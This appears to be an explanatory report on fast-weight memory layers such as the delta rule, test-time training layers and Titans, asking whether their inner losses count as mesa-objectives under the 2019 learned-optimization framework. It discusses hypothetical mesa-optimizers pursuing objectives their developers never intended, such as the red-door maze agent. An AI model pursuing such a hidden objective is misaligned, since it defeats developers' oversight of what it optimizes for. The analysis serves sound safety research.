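# Do online memorization objectives count as goal-directed mesa-objectives?

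## How does a network memorize by optimizing, and why ask whether it has a goal?

An online memorization objective is a loss function that a memory inside a neural network lowers while the network is running, so that the memory can later reproduce what the network has just read. Like the rest of the network, the memory consists of adjustable numbers called weights, but its weights keep changing after training ends. For each new piece of text, the memory takes a small step of gradient descent, the same method engineers use to train networks. AI safety researchers call trained networks that do their own optimization mesa-optimizers, and worry that these networks may optimize for something their developers never intended.

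The memory exists to limit the computation that long texts require. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers keep a record of every earlier token and compare each new token with all of them. This is accurate, but the record keeps growing, and the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer instead compresses everything so far into a state of fixed size. Each token then takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but some information has to be lost.

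The fixed-size state can be the weights of a second, smaller network. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, in which one network learns to produce changes to the weights of another. The weights that change with every token are called fast weights, and they make up the memory. The rest of the model is the surrounding network, whose weights are called slow weights.

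Such a model therefore has two learning processes, one nested inside the other. The outer loop is ordinary training. Developers run the model on a very large amount of text and adjust the slow weights to lower the outer loss, which for a language model is the error in predicting the next token. This happens once, before anyone uses the model. The inner loop changes the memory as the model processes a single text, and it runs during both training and use. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes slow weights, which stay fixed once the model is in use, from fast weights, which continue to change.

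During training, the inner loop updates the memory token by token as the model reads a passage, and the surrounding network uses the memory's output to make predictions. The outer loop then backpropagates the prediction error through this whole process, including the inner loop's gradient steps, which requires taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop therefore moves the slow weights toward values that make the memory's updates useful for predicting text, but it does not store any particular text in the memory.

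### One token, step by step

When a token reaches the memory layer, it is already a vector x, which is a list of numbers. Three matrices of slow weights turn x into three more vectors. The key k is the address to write at, the value v is the content to write there, and the query q is the address to read from.

The memory M is a function that takes an address and returns some content. Before the write, the layer computes what M returns at the key and compares it with the value. The inner loss is half the squared distance between the two:

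½‖M(k) − v‖²

If the memory already returns v at k, the loss is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the layer moves the memory's weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a memory that is a single matrix, the gradient is the error M(k) − v multiplied by the key, as *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) derives, and the update subtracts that gradient times a step size η:

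new M = M − η (Mk − v)kᵀ

Last comes the read. The layer applies the updated memory to the query and passes the result, M(q), on to the rest of the network. Reading leaves the memory as it was. (Some papers drop the ½ from the loss. That doubles the gradient, and halving the step size cancels the difference.)

A memory of two numbers, w = (w₁, w₂), is enough to show all of this. Each value is a single number, and the memory's output for a key k = (k₁, k₂) is the sum w₁k₁ + w₂k₂. The step size is 1, every key has length 1, and the memory starts at w = (0, 0).

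Suppose a network is storing the value 3 at key A = (1, 0). Its memory initially returns 0 there, so the error is −3 and the gradient is −3 times the key, or (−3, 0). Subtracting the gradient from the weights gives w = (3, 0), and the memory now returns 3 at A.

The next step writes the value 1 at key B = (0.6, 0.8). The two keys point partly in the same direction, so the memory already returns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 at B, although no earlier step stored anything there. The error is 0.8, the gradient is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), and the memory becomes (2.52, −0.64).

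| | Memory w | Read at A | Read at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After writing 3 at A | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 |
| After writing 1 at B | (2.52, −0.64) | 2.52 | 1 |

The write at B corrected the answer there exactly, because the step size and the key's length were both one, but it damaged what was stored at A. *OSDN* (2026) gives the general rule that a write to a matrix memory shifts the answer at the key by the step size, times the squared length of the key, times the error before the write. With a step size of one half, the answer at B would have moved only from 1.8 to 1.4. The damage at A is the error at B times the overlap between the keys, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If B had been (0, 1), at a right angle to A, the write would not have damaged A. But a memory with two numbers has room for only two keys at right angles to each other, and real memories, though much larger, also run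 out of room for such keys when a text is long enough.

With w = (3, −1), the memory would return both values correctly. The update did not reach this setting because the inner loss at each token depends only on that token. When the memory writes B, the loss has no term for A, so what the memory then returns at A is a side effect of the update.

A query doesn't have to match any key either. Reading the final memory at (0, 1) returns −0.64, a number that no step stored. The result is a blend of everything written so far, weighted by how closely the query lines up with each key.

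This update is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train a simple network. Irie and Gershman point out that the rule is normally used in training, but here it runs in the forward pass, the computation by which a model produces its output. The surrounding network supplies the input, the target and often the step size.

Released models now use layers of this sort. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, three of every four sequence-processing layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which write to a small fast-weight memory by the delta rule (Raschka, *hybrid attention*). Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses a refinement of the same layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 of these among the 93 layers of its text network, and the same 69 in its November successor, K3.1 Pro. The remaining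 layers in both families use attention, so the models can still look up individual earlier tokens directly.

### Test-time training layers and Titans

The memories in Qwen and Kimi are matrices. Two research designs treat the memory more explicitly as a model being trained, and most of the argument about inner objectives concerns designs like these.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, wanted a recurrent layer that could make good use of long texts. Later tokens in a text should be easier to predict because more context precedes them. Transformers kept improving in this way throughout a context of 32,000 tokens, but Mamba, a popular recurrent model at the time, stopped improving after about 16,000. The researchers noted that training a language model compresses an enormous amount of text into its weights, and that people can retrieve knowledge from the model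 by asking it questions. So they made the layer's state a small model and made each update a step of training on the text being read. They called these test-time training layers because "test time" is the field's term for the period when a model is in use.

The memory is a matrix in TTT-Linear and a small two-layer network in TTT-MLP. In TTT-MLP, a single step moves the answer toward the value but does not reach it. The outer loop learns the three projections, the memory's starting weights, and a rule that sets the step size for each token. The memory starts every text from those same weights, so nothing it learns in one document carries over to the next.

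Computing each gradient from the latest memory would force the hardware to process tokens one at a time. Sun and colleagues instead processed tokens in batches of 16 and computed all the gradients in a batch from the memory as it stood when the batch began. If A and B from the example are in the same batch, the write at B no longer takes account of what the write at A stored. The memory then ends at (3.6, 0.8) and returns 2.8 at B, where the value was 1. In their tests, the model predicted text better with smaller batches, and they chose 16 to balance quality against speed.

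In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, both versions kept improving with more context at lengths where Mamba had stopped improving. The inner loop also optimizes in the ordinary sense of the word. When Sun and colleagues measured the inner loss in a network of 125 million parameters, a single step lowered the loss on the current token on average, and the gain over the starting weights grew as the text went on, though the loss never reached zero.

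The other design, *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), adds a long-term memory to work alongside attention. Attention with a limited window serves as an exact short-term memory of recent tokens, while a small network trained in the inner loop stores information from tokens that have left the window. *Titans* tests three ways of connecting the two. The memory's output can be included in the input that attention reads, a gate can combine it with attention's output, or the memory can be another layer in the stack. The paper reports that the models work on contexts of more than two million tokens in tests that require retrieving a fact hidden in a long text.

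Titans uses the same squared error between M(k) and v, and calls its gradient "surprise". The word comes from the psychological observation that people remember unexpected events better than routine ones. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's account for general readers, gives the example of a memory that has been summarizing a financial report when a picture of a banana peel appears. The gradient is large, so the memory changes a lot. Surprise in this sense is only a gradient, though the word can suggest more. In the two-number example, the surprise is a vector of length 3 at A and 0.8 at B, because that is how far off the memory was.

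*Titans* adds two things to the plain gradient step. Momentum carries part of each change over into the next, on the reasoning that what follows a surprising moment may deserve storing even if it is not surprising in itself. Forgetting shrinks the old memory a little before each write, to free up room. With S for the running change, the update is:

S = η × (previous S) − θ × gradient

new M = (1 − α) × M + S

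Here θ is the step size, and η, which was the step size before, sets how much momentum is kept. The parameter α sets how much of the memory is erased, from none at 0 to all at 1. The network computes all three from the current token, using slow weights that the outer loop trained.

Neither momentum nor forgetting helps the memory fit the current token. If the example is rerun with θ = 1, no forgetting and half the momentum kept, the write at B also repeats half of the earlier change at A. The memory ends at (4.02, −0.64), and B returns 1.9. It returned 1.8 before the write, and its value was 1, so the step made the current inner loss worse. With α = 0.1 and no momentum, B returns 0.82, short of its value, because forgetting shrank the memory during the write. These are toy settings, and a trained model can learn milder ones. Still, "the memory minimizes its squared error" is only a rough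 description of Titans, even on paper. The details have also been somewhat hard to check, because the original paper came without code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the model, had to settle several design choices that the description left open.

In both designs, people chose the form of the inner loss. Sun and colleagues began with a memory that reconstructs each token from a corrupted copy, then replaced the corruption with learned projections. The outer loop therefore determines which features of a token become the key and which become the value, but Sun and colleagues chose to train the memory on the squared error between its answer and the value. Google's account lists the memory's internal objective as one of four design choices, along with the memory's structure, its way of forgetting and its optimization algorithm, and reports a variant whose loss is less sensitive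 to outliers. The squared-error recipe is now common enough to have a name, key-value binding, and *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes it as the core of many recent designs, including Titans. Because this loss is written in the source code, nobody had to probe a trained network to find it.

### The worry about learned optimization

The vocabulary for the worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), and the rest of this report uses three of the paper's terms.

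- The base optimizer is the training process that produces a model, usually gradient descent on some loss.
- A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself carries out optimization.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion by which a mesa-optimizer chooses among its possible outputs.

Their concern is that the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, the criterion used in training, without anyone noticing. For example, an agent might be trained to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that optimizes for reaching doors and one that optimizes for reaching red things would behave identically in training and earn identical scores. In a building with blue doors and some red furniture, only the first would still head for the door. The second could navigate just as well, which is troubling because it would use that skill to pursue the wrong aim. *Deep Learning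 for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, extends the point to language models, since a flexible model trained by gradient descent only to predict the next word could in principle come to optimize for something of its own.

Fast-weight memories look like an existing case of mesa-optimization. After writing down the loss that each kind of memory lowers, Irie and Gershman note that a trained model that internally optimizes some objective is often called a mesa-optimizer, citing Hubinger and colleagues for the term. They express no alarm about this. Most people who build these layers describe them in terms of storage and retrieval, a reading that *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports as the common one and then disputes. The memory and mesa-optimization literatures use the same words for what may be very different things.

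People already worry that a trained model could optimize for something of its own. A fast-weight memory visibly optimizes something at every token it processes, which raises the question of whether this is the kind of optimization they worry about.

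## Does the inner loop fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer?

The definition of a mesa-optimizer has several parts, and the memory meets some of them much more easily than others. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" if it internally searches a range of options for ones that score well on an objective function that it explicitly represents. The options can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that the base optimizer found while looking for a model that does some task well, and programmers do not specify its mesa-objective directly.

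Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm, so the paper does not count it as an optimizer. The optimizer was its designer, who searched through possible objects for one that would hold the water in. Most neural networks are like bottle caps. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't run an optimization algorithm when it labels a picture.

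In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why researchers need to look inside a model to tell whether it is an optimizer. Two models can behave identically throughout training even if one optimizes for something and the other follows a collection of rules of thumb, and they may then behave very differently in new situations. Looking inside is hard for most networks because researchers can't easily read an algorithm off the trained weights. The memory is an exception because engineers wrote its update rule, so everyone agrees on what it computes and disagrees only about what to call it.

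### Is one gradient step a search?

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective. The inner loop is a learning algorithm whose parameters are the memory's weights, so on the plainest reading of the definition, it is a mesa-optimizer.

But very little searching happens at any one token. When the two-number memory wrote the value 1 at key B, its weights moved from (3, 0) to (2.52, −0.64). Every other point on the line 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 would also have returned 1 at B. The update used a formula to calculate the point on that line nearest the old weights, without trying or comparing alternatives, much as someone solves 2x = 6 by dividing rather than by testing different numbers.

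Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the mesa-optimization paper, distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can try out candidates and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets a single path, like a heat-seeking missile that steers by its sensors, where each turn affects where it can go next. Demski argues that the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer covers selection but not control, which excludes some fairly capable systems. A guided missile that steered by explicit formulas and never searched would have no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense, even if it used a model of the world to work out how to reach its target.

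The delta rule looks a lot like control. At each token, the layer measures the gap between what the memory returns and what it should return, then corrects some or all of it, much as a thermostat does. It can't go back and try a different write. The intermediate states matter too, since the network reads from the memory throughout the text and each write may damage what earlier ones stored. Demski considers drawing the line here, between processes where only the end result counts and processes where every step does. The essay gives the example of training a neural network by gradient descent inside a live website, which nobody would want to do because live code has to work acceptably from the start. A fast-weight layer works in roughly this way, since its memory is trained while the network is using it.

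However, Demski also firmly classes stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, as selection, and the inner loop closely resembles it. Ordinary training often takes one step on a batch of examples and never sees that batch again. If a million such steps amount to a search, it is hard to say why the steps a memory takes over a long text don't amount to one too. Sun and colleagues found that the memory's advantage over its starting weights grew as the text went on, which supports this view. So a long run of writes is a search in a weak sense, though a single write is barely one. The definition isn't precise enough to support a stronger conclusion. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing the same object, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

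A few memories search in a stronger sense. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that runs an iterative solver until its answer is accurate enough, so the number of iterations varies with the text.

### Where is the objective?

The definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. Loss equations in papers can make this requirement look easier to meet than it is, because researchers often derive a loss for a layer that others designed without one.

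Von Oswald and colleagues do this for several popular layers. One of their losses is −v·(Mk), which is low when the memory's answer at k is large and points the same way as v. Its gradient with respect to M is −vkᵀ, so a gradient step of size β gives:

new M = M + β vkᵀ

This is linear attention, a layer that stores a running sum of key-value products and reads it with a query. The same method turns the squared error into the delta rule.

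An engineer can write a linear attention layer without knowing that its update can be derived from a loss. The code multiplies the value by the key and adds the result to the memory, without computing an error or using what the memory already returns. In the two-number example, with β = 1, it would store (3, 0) for the first token, then add (0.6, 0.8) for the second and reach (3.6, 0.8). The answer at B would rise from 1.8 to 2.8, further from the target value of 1. That step lowers the derived loss from −1.8 to −2.8 but increases the squared error. The derived loss also has no minimum, since a larger M in the right direction always lowers it further. (Layers that forget add a term that limits the size of M.) Because the derived loss appears nowhere in the code and has no minimum, it is better regarded as a description of the update than as something the layer represents.

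The delta rule is an intermediate case. It computes the error Mk − v, so it represents a target and the distance from it, as a thermostat represents the temperature someone set. But it never has to compute the loss, ½‖Mk − v‖², because the update needs only the error and the key.

We also can't tell from the update which loss it comes from. With a step size of one half, the write at B takes the weights from (3, 0) to (2.76, −0.32) and the answer from 1.8 to 1.4. This is one gradient step on the squared error, and it moves the answer halfway to the target. The new weights also exactly minimize the sum of the squared error at B (without the ½) and the squared distance the weights move. The first description makes the write a partial step toward perfect recall, while the second makes it the best compromise between recalling the new value and leaving the old memory alone. Nothing in the code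 favors either description. Designers have derived layers both ways. Von Oswald and colleagues point to Longhorn, whose designers began by minimizing a quadratic loss on the latest token and arrived at a variant of the delta rule.

The case for an explicit objective is stronger for a deep memory, which is a network of several layers. Working out its gradient by hand is tedious, so designers can write the loss as an expression in the source code and let software differentiate it. The source code then contains the objective, and if designers replace the squared error with another loss, the software derives the new update.

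It is less clear whether the running model contains the loss. The software turns the loss expression into a fixed series of additions and multiplications that takes the key, the value and the current weights and returns new weights. The delta rule does the same in fewer operations. Even in a deep memory, the layer moves its weights in the direction given by the gradient and does not use the loss to rank candidate settings.

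### The dispute over transformers that imitate gradient descent

In 2022, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued about almost the same problem in ordinary transformers. They were discussing *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a paper by von Oswald and colleagues on how transformers pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights. The researchers first chose weights by hand so that one layer of linear attention transformed its data exactly as a gradient step on a regression loss would. They then trained small attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks, without programming in a gradient step. In some cases training arrived at the hand-chosen weights, and in others the transformer and gradient descent produced very similar models. The abstract of the version published in 2023 says that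 trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers".

LawrenceC summarized the work in a forum post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). Another user, davidad, commented that "this is strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Someone objected that most of the worry concerns systems that weigh the real-world consequences of their outputs. LawrenceC replied by quoting the 2019 definition, which requires only that training produce a system that uses an optimization algorithm to optimize a particular objective. The transformers meet this definition because training produced them and they use gradient descent to minimize squared error. LawrenceC added that if only power-seeking agents counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not be an optimizer either.

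The user nostalgebraist denied that the transformers met even the literal definition, because they do not explicitly represent an objective. Some programs can take the derivative of any function they receive, but the trained transformers compute a single fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of something. Nobody could "retarget" them toward a different loss, such as the absolute error, without building a different formula. If retargeting isn't required, nostalgebraist argued, "optimizer" becomes "vacuous", because for any program one can invent a function that is maximized by whatever the program does. While nostalgebraist accepted that the transformers implement gradient-descent-on-squared-error as one indivisible thing, they did not accept that the transformers implement gradient descent and apply it to squared error.

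The 2019 paper supports part of this argument. Hubinger and colleagues note that if only behavior counts, even a brick has an objective, which scores 1 when the brick does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. They call such an objective neither interesting nor useful to know about. Optimizers must therefore differ from bricks in their internals, and retargetability is one candidate for that difference.

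LawrenceC thought the idea made sense and added a link to it in the post, but asked how it would work in practice. Would it be enough if the right prompt could switch a transformer between three different losses? What if no prompt could, but changing one number inside the network could? A large enough change would replace the optimizer instead of retargeting it, and LawrenceC suspected that there might be no clear cutoff.

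Fast-weight memories show how awkward the cutoff is. To switch the two-number memory from squared error to absolute error, an engineer only has to replace the error in the update with its sign. At B the error was 0.8, so with a step size of 1 the new rule would subtract the whole key instead of 0.8 of it. The weights would become (2.4, −0.8) and the answer would be 0.8, slightly overshooting the value of 1. In a deep memory, the engineer would only have to change the loss expression, but the trained model can't make the edit in either case.

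At every token, the surrounding network gives the memory a new value, and the same update rule pushes the memory's answer toward that value. In ordinary training, people treat a new labeled example as more data for the same objective. By that standard, the memory always has the same objective and fails nostalgebraist's test while it runs, although one could instead call the changing values constant retargeting.

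The objection works well against linear attention, where the loss is an after-the-fact description, but less well against a deep memory with a written-out loss. It may also exclude systems that do optimize. A chess program whose scoring rule could not be separated from its search would still choose moves by looking ahead, and it would still be playing to win. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, another forum post, points out that most human optimization is implicit, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude humans, even though the paper uses human brains, which evolution produced, to illustrate mesa-optimizers. A memory's lack of an explicit objective is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to stop worrying about it.

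### Did training find the optimizer?

The transformers in that dispute had at least learned their gradient step. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post skeptical of such findings, explains that they attracted attention because nothing in GPT's architecture would lead anyone to expect it to optimize. In a fast-weight memory, the optimization is explicit in the code.

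This difference matters because Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective as whatever objective the base optimizer found that performed well in training. They worry about safety because an objective that nobody specified may differ from the base objective. Titans and the paper by Sun and colleagues both specify the squared error explicitly. The inner loss does differ from the outer loss, since recalling a value is different from predicting the next token, but the designers chose that difference and published it.

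Hubinger and colleagues discuss two earlier systems with built-in optimization. TreeQN is a reinforcement learning agent that searches a tree of possible futures to estimate how good an action is. They call it an optimizer "by design", and imagine that a different network might learn a similar algorithm. Universal Planning Networks are a closer match for a fast-weight memory, because they run gradient descent inside the network, using automatic differentiation. The paper presents them as a learned system that performs optimization, but notes that the optimization is built in. It then cites evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, so training might one day produce all of such an agent, including its internal optimization steps. By this precedent, a fast-weight layer performs optimization, but it isn't an example of what the paper warns about, because its optimization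 is also built in.

Later passages make the distinction less clear. Hubinger and colleagues propose hard-coded optimization as a possible safety measure. If developers build a strong search into a system, as the best Go and chess programs of the time did, a second search learned in training would add less. Building it in could also let developers "directly specify or train the mesa-objective". This wording allows people to specify a mesa-objective, which the opening definition rules out, so a reader could cite it to support calling the memory's squared error a mesa-objective. But the passage describes a powerful built-in optimizer acting on a learned prediction of the base objective, and it warns that the prediction could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

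A fast-weight memory probably doesn't give much of this protection. It optimizes only for recall, so at most it removes a reason for the network to learn its own way of storing associations. It does none of the planning that the network might otherwise learn to do. The same paper also says that the ability to save and recall information makes mesa-optimization easier, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a complicated search. It gives recurrent networks as a simple example. Both this effect and the protective one are hypotheses that the paper does not test.

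Training determines part of what the memory optimizes, because the outer loop sets the projections that produce k and v. For example, if training set the value projection to pick out a word's grammatical role, the memory would store grammatical roles, even though no engineer had specified that. The objective is therefore learned to a limited extent, and to a greater extent in designs that learn the inner loss itself.

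### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

The prefix "mesa" (below) is meant as the opposite of "meta" (above). A meta-optimizer works one level above the base optimizer, and its task is optimization, as with a system that engineers build to tune their gradient descent. Mesa-optimization happens one level below the base optimizer, when a model comes to optimize because doing so helps with some other task.

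Fast-weight models have features of both mesa-optimization and meta-learning. The term "mesa" suits them because their outer loss measures next-token prediction, which is not an optimization task. But the outer loop lowers this loss partly by improving an inner learner, as meta-learning methods do. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) study a small trained transformer whose behavior matched one gradient step with a learned step size and learned starting weights. They describe it as an in-context variant of model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps will adapt it to a new task.

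On AXRP, Hubinger described mesa-optimization as the case in which the training process itself becomes a meta-optimizer. "Mesa-optimization" and "meta-learning" can therefore both describe the same system with two levels of optimization, and they differ in whether anyone intended to create the lower level. Engineers deliberately created the inner loop of a fast-weight model, so "meta-learning" is the better name for it.

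### A looser use of the word

Machine learning researchers have also used "mesa-optimization" in a narrower and less alarming sense than a network with its own aims. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict artificial sequences, including some in which a fixed matrix governs how each state leads to the next. They hypothesized that the network estimates this matrix as it reads, by lowering its squared prediction error on the sequence so far, and then uses the estimate to predict what comes next. They call that squared error the mesa-objective.

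The evidence was strong for the simplest networks. After training, a single layer of linear attention carried out one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper linear networks became so structured that a formula with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss. The evidence for standard transformers was less direct. A simple readout of the internal activations predicted the next observation better at deeper layers, and the overall error fell with more context in nearly the same way as in the proposed algorithm.

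Von Oswald and colleagues say they chose the term "mesa-optimizer" "to emphasize that it is acquired through training" rather than inherent to the model. Their usage keeps the 2019 requirement that training must find the optimizer, but it is looser because an ordinary regression fit counts as an objective. A fast-weight memory still doesn't qualify by this standard, and the same paper describes DeltaNet, a layer that uses the delta rule, as "hardwired" to take one gradient step per token.

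The researchers later extended the word "mesa" to an optimizer they had designed themselves. After finding signs of a learned regression algorithm, they built a layer that solves the regression optimally and named it the mesa-layer. Its 2025 successor, MesaNet, is a language model with a similar solver built into its layers. MesaNet takes its name from the earlier work on learned optimizers, but engineers wrote its solver instead of leaving training to produce one.

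### Does the inner loss choose the model's outputs?

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that implements an optimization process, and they warn against treating it as a "subsystem" or "subagent" inside the network. A fast-weight memory is only one component, and a large model such as Kimi K3 has dozens of layers with such memories, each taking optimization steps on its own keys and values. No part of the model adds their inner losses together or trades one off against another, so it would be hard to name a single inner objective for the whole model.

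On a lenient reading, a network that contains an optimization process also implements one. That reading is fair, and the paper's own examples of built-in optimization contain learned parts that do no searching. But the search in a chess program determines which move to play, while the memory's optimization determines only what the memory will return. The model's output also depends on what the surrounding network does afterward.

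The memory fits the definition worst here, because a mesa-objective has to be the criterion for choosing between possible outputs. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token. The inner loss compares the memory's answer at a key with a value, and the update then changes the memory's weights. The loss never compares two tokens, or two probabilities for the same token. If an engineer reversed the sign of the slow weights that carry one memory's answers to the rest of the network, then ran the model on the same text, that memory would make the same writes and reach the same inner loss at every token. But its answers might now make a token less likely where they had made it more likely, so the inner loss can't be what selects the token.

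The label has some support, because the definition of an optimizer allows a search over policies, and a memory can be seen as a small policy that determines an answer for every address. Choosing the memory's weights chooses those answers, which affect the output. But this makes the inner loss only one of many influences on the output, which is much less than a criterion for selecting it.

The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied in 2023 come closer to fitting the definition. In their account, the network fits a matrix to predict each observation from the one before, then applies that matrix to the latest observation to produce its output. The inner objective and the output both concern predicting the next observation, so doing better on the objective generally means a better prediction. In a memory that binds keys to values, more accurate recall improves prediction only if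 the outer loop has made recall useful for it.

The table applies each part of the definition to the memory under two readings. The literal reading gives the paper's words their broadest meaning. The strict reading requires that a search compare candidates and that the running system represent an objective separately from its update rule.

| Part of the definition | Literal reading | Strict reading |
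|---|---|---|
| Searches internally | Yes, as learning algorithms do | Doubtful for a single gradient step; closer for an iterative solver |
| Represents its objective explicitly | Yes for a deep memory with a written-out loss; arguable for the delta rule; no for linear attention | No for fixed formulas; doubtful for a deep memory |
| Found by the base optimizer, not specified by programmers | No, though training decides what the keys and values contain | No |
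| Is the model as a whole | Yes, if containing an optimization process is enough | No, the memory is one component |
| Objective selects among the model's outputs | Only indirectly, through the memory's answers | No, it selects memory weights |

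## Is the update better described as a write to a data structure?

Engineers who build memory layers also call the update a "write". *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) sorts layers by their "write rule", and *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) lists the "memory write operation" of 19 models. On this view, the memory is a data structure, a way of organizing information so that a program can retrieve it later. The update stores a value at the address given by its key. Databases do the same thing, and people don't usually think of them as having goals.

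The two descriptions are hard to tell apart because they often come to the same arithmetic. Most write rules in use can be derived from a loss, and the update rules that come from most losses look like sensible ways to store data.

### Three losses and what they store

In the earlier two-number memory example, the network stores 3 at key A = (1, 0) and then 1 at key B = (0.6, 0.8), with a step size of 1.

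The dot-product loss, −v·(Mk), gives linear attention, whose running sum of values times keys ends at (3.6, 0.8), as the previous section showed.

The squared error on the latest pair gives the delta rule, which ends at (2.52, −0.64). *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes this update in terms of storage. The layer looks up the old value at the key, deletes it, and writes a blend of the old and new values. With a step size of 1 and keys of length 1, the blend is just the new value, so at B the layer replaces 1.8 with 1.

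The last loss is the squared error added up over every pair so far, ½Σ‖Mkᵢ − vᵢ‖². Its gradient is Σ(Mkᵢ − vᵢ)kᵢᵀ, and setting that to zero gives the best-fitting memory directly:

M = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket is linear attention's running sum. The second records how much the keys overlap, and multiplying by its inverse removes the interference between them. In the example this turns (3.6, 0.8) into (3, −1), the setting that returns both values correctly. A layer that works this way doesn't need to keep the old pairs, because it can update both brackets as tokens arrive. Engineers call that procedure recursive least squares.

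| Inner loss | Final memory | Read at A (stored 3) | Read at B (stored 1) | Read at (0, 1), never written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Squared error, latest pair | (2.52, −0.64) | 2.52 | 1 | −0.64 |
| Squared error, all pairs | (3, −1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The rules also differ when a network writes twice to the same address. Suppose it stores 3 at A in an empty memory and then stores 5 there. Linear attention adds the values and returns 8. The delta rule overwrites the first value and returns 5. Full least squares returns the average, 4. All three are ordinary operations for a data structure, and which one is best depends on what the network has to store.

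Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, simulated this kind of rewriting with keys of 128 numbers, using a different noisy copy of the key for each write. The score was the answer's similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. With no noise, the delta rule scored 0.999, so almost nothing of the old value was left. At the highest noise level it scored 0.128, because the second write no longer went to the same address as the first. Linear attention scored about zero at every noise level, since it held both values equally.

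If B had been (0, 1), at a right angle to A, all three losses would have led to the same memory, (3, 1). Wang and colleagues point out more generally that linear attention is the best possible linear memory only when the keys have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. So for these memories the choice of loss matters because keys overlap or repeat. A hard disk can save a file without solving a regression problem because each file has its own space, but a fast-weight memory has to fit many pairs into the same few numbers, and the inner loss determines which pairs are recalled less accurately when they conflict.

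Hu tested how much trained models rely on correcting what is in memory rather than simply adding to it. In two released language models with TTT-Linear layers, Hu removed the part of the update that comes from the memory's current output. On the text of *War and Peace*, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 3%, while stopping all writes multiplied it by more than four. On this text, the models depend on writes but much less on the explicit correction. This is weaker evidence against the delta rule than it may seem, because TTT-Linear normalizes the memory's output before computing the error, so the rest of the update still depended on what the memory held. The test also didn't include facts that change partway through a text, where correction should matter most.

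### One recipe for nearly every layer

Wang and colleagues argue that most modern sequence layers perform what they call test-time regression, which means fitting a function to the key-value pairs seen so far. A designer chooses how much weight each pair gets, what kind of function the memory can be, and how to fit it. Behrouz and colleagues' Miras framework uses the same four design choices as Google's account of Titans. It treats forgetting as a retention term, which keeps the new memory close to the old one.

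Suppose a layer picks the new memory M that minimizes

−2v·(Mk) + ‖M − αM_old‖²

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives M = αM_old + vkᵀ. With α = 0.9, the layer shrinks everything in the memory by a tenth and then adds the new pair. If the surrounding network computes α afresh for each token, this is the update in Mamba-2, a successor to the Mamba model that Sun and colleagues compared their layers with. Replacing the dot product with the squared error leads to the gated delta rule that Qwen3.5 uses.

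Even the softmax attention in ordinary transformers fits the recipe. Here the memory is the full list of pairs, and the regression happens separately for each query. For a query q, the layer looks for the single answer c that minimizes

Σ s(kᵢ, q)‖vᵢ − c‖²

where the weight s(kᵢ, q) is the exponential of the dot product between key and query, so pairs with similar keys count for more. The best c is the weighted average of the stored values, and that average is exactly what attention outputs. Sun and colleagues proved the equivalence, using a method that statisticians call the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. (Wang and colleagues add that keys and queries should have a fixed length, as they do in some large transformers. Otherwise a very long key can get a large weight without being close to the query.)

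With weights computed directly from the example's keys, attention returns 2.20 at A and 1.80 at B, which is poor recall. If training had made all the dot products ten times larger, it would return 2.96 and 1.04. The layer doesn't take a gradient step or compute an error in either case. Sun and colleagues describe attention's update as appending a key and a value to a list, which is a simple write to a data structure.

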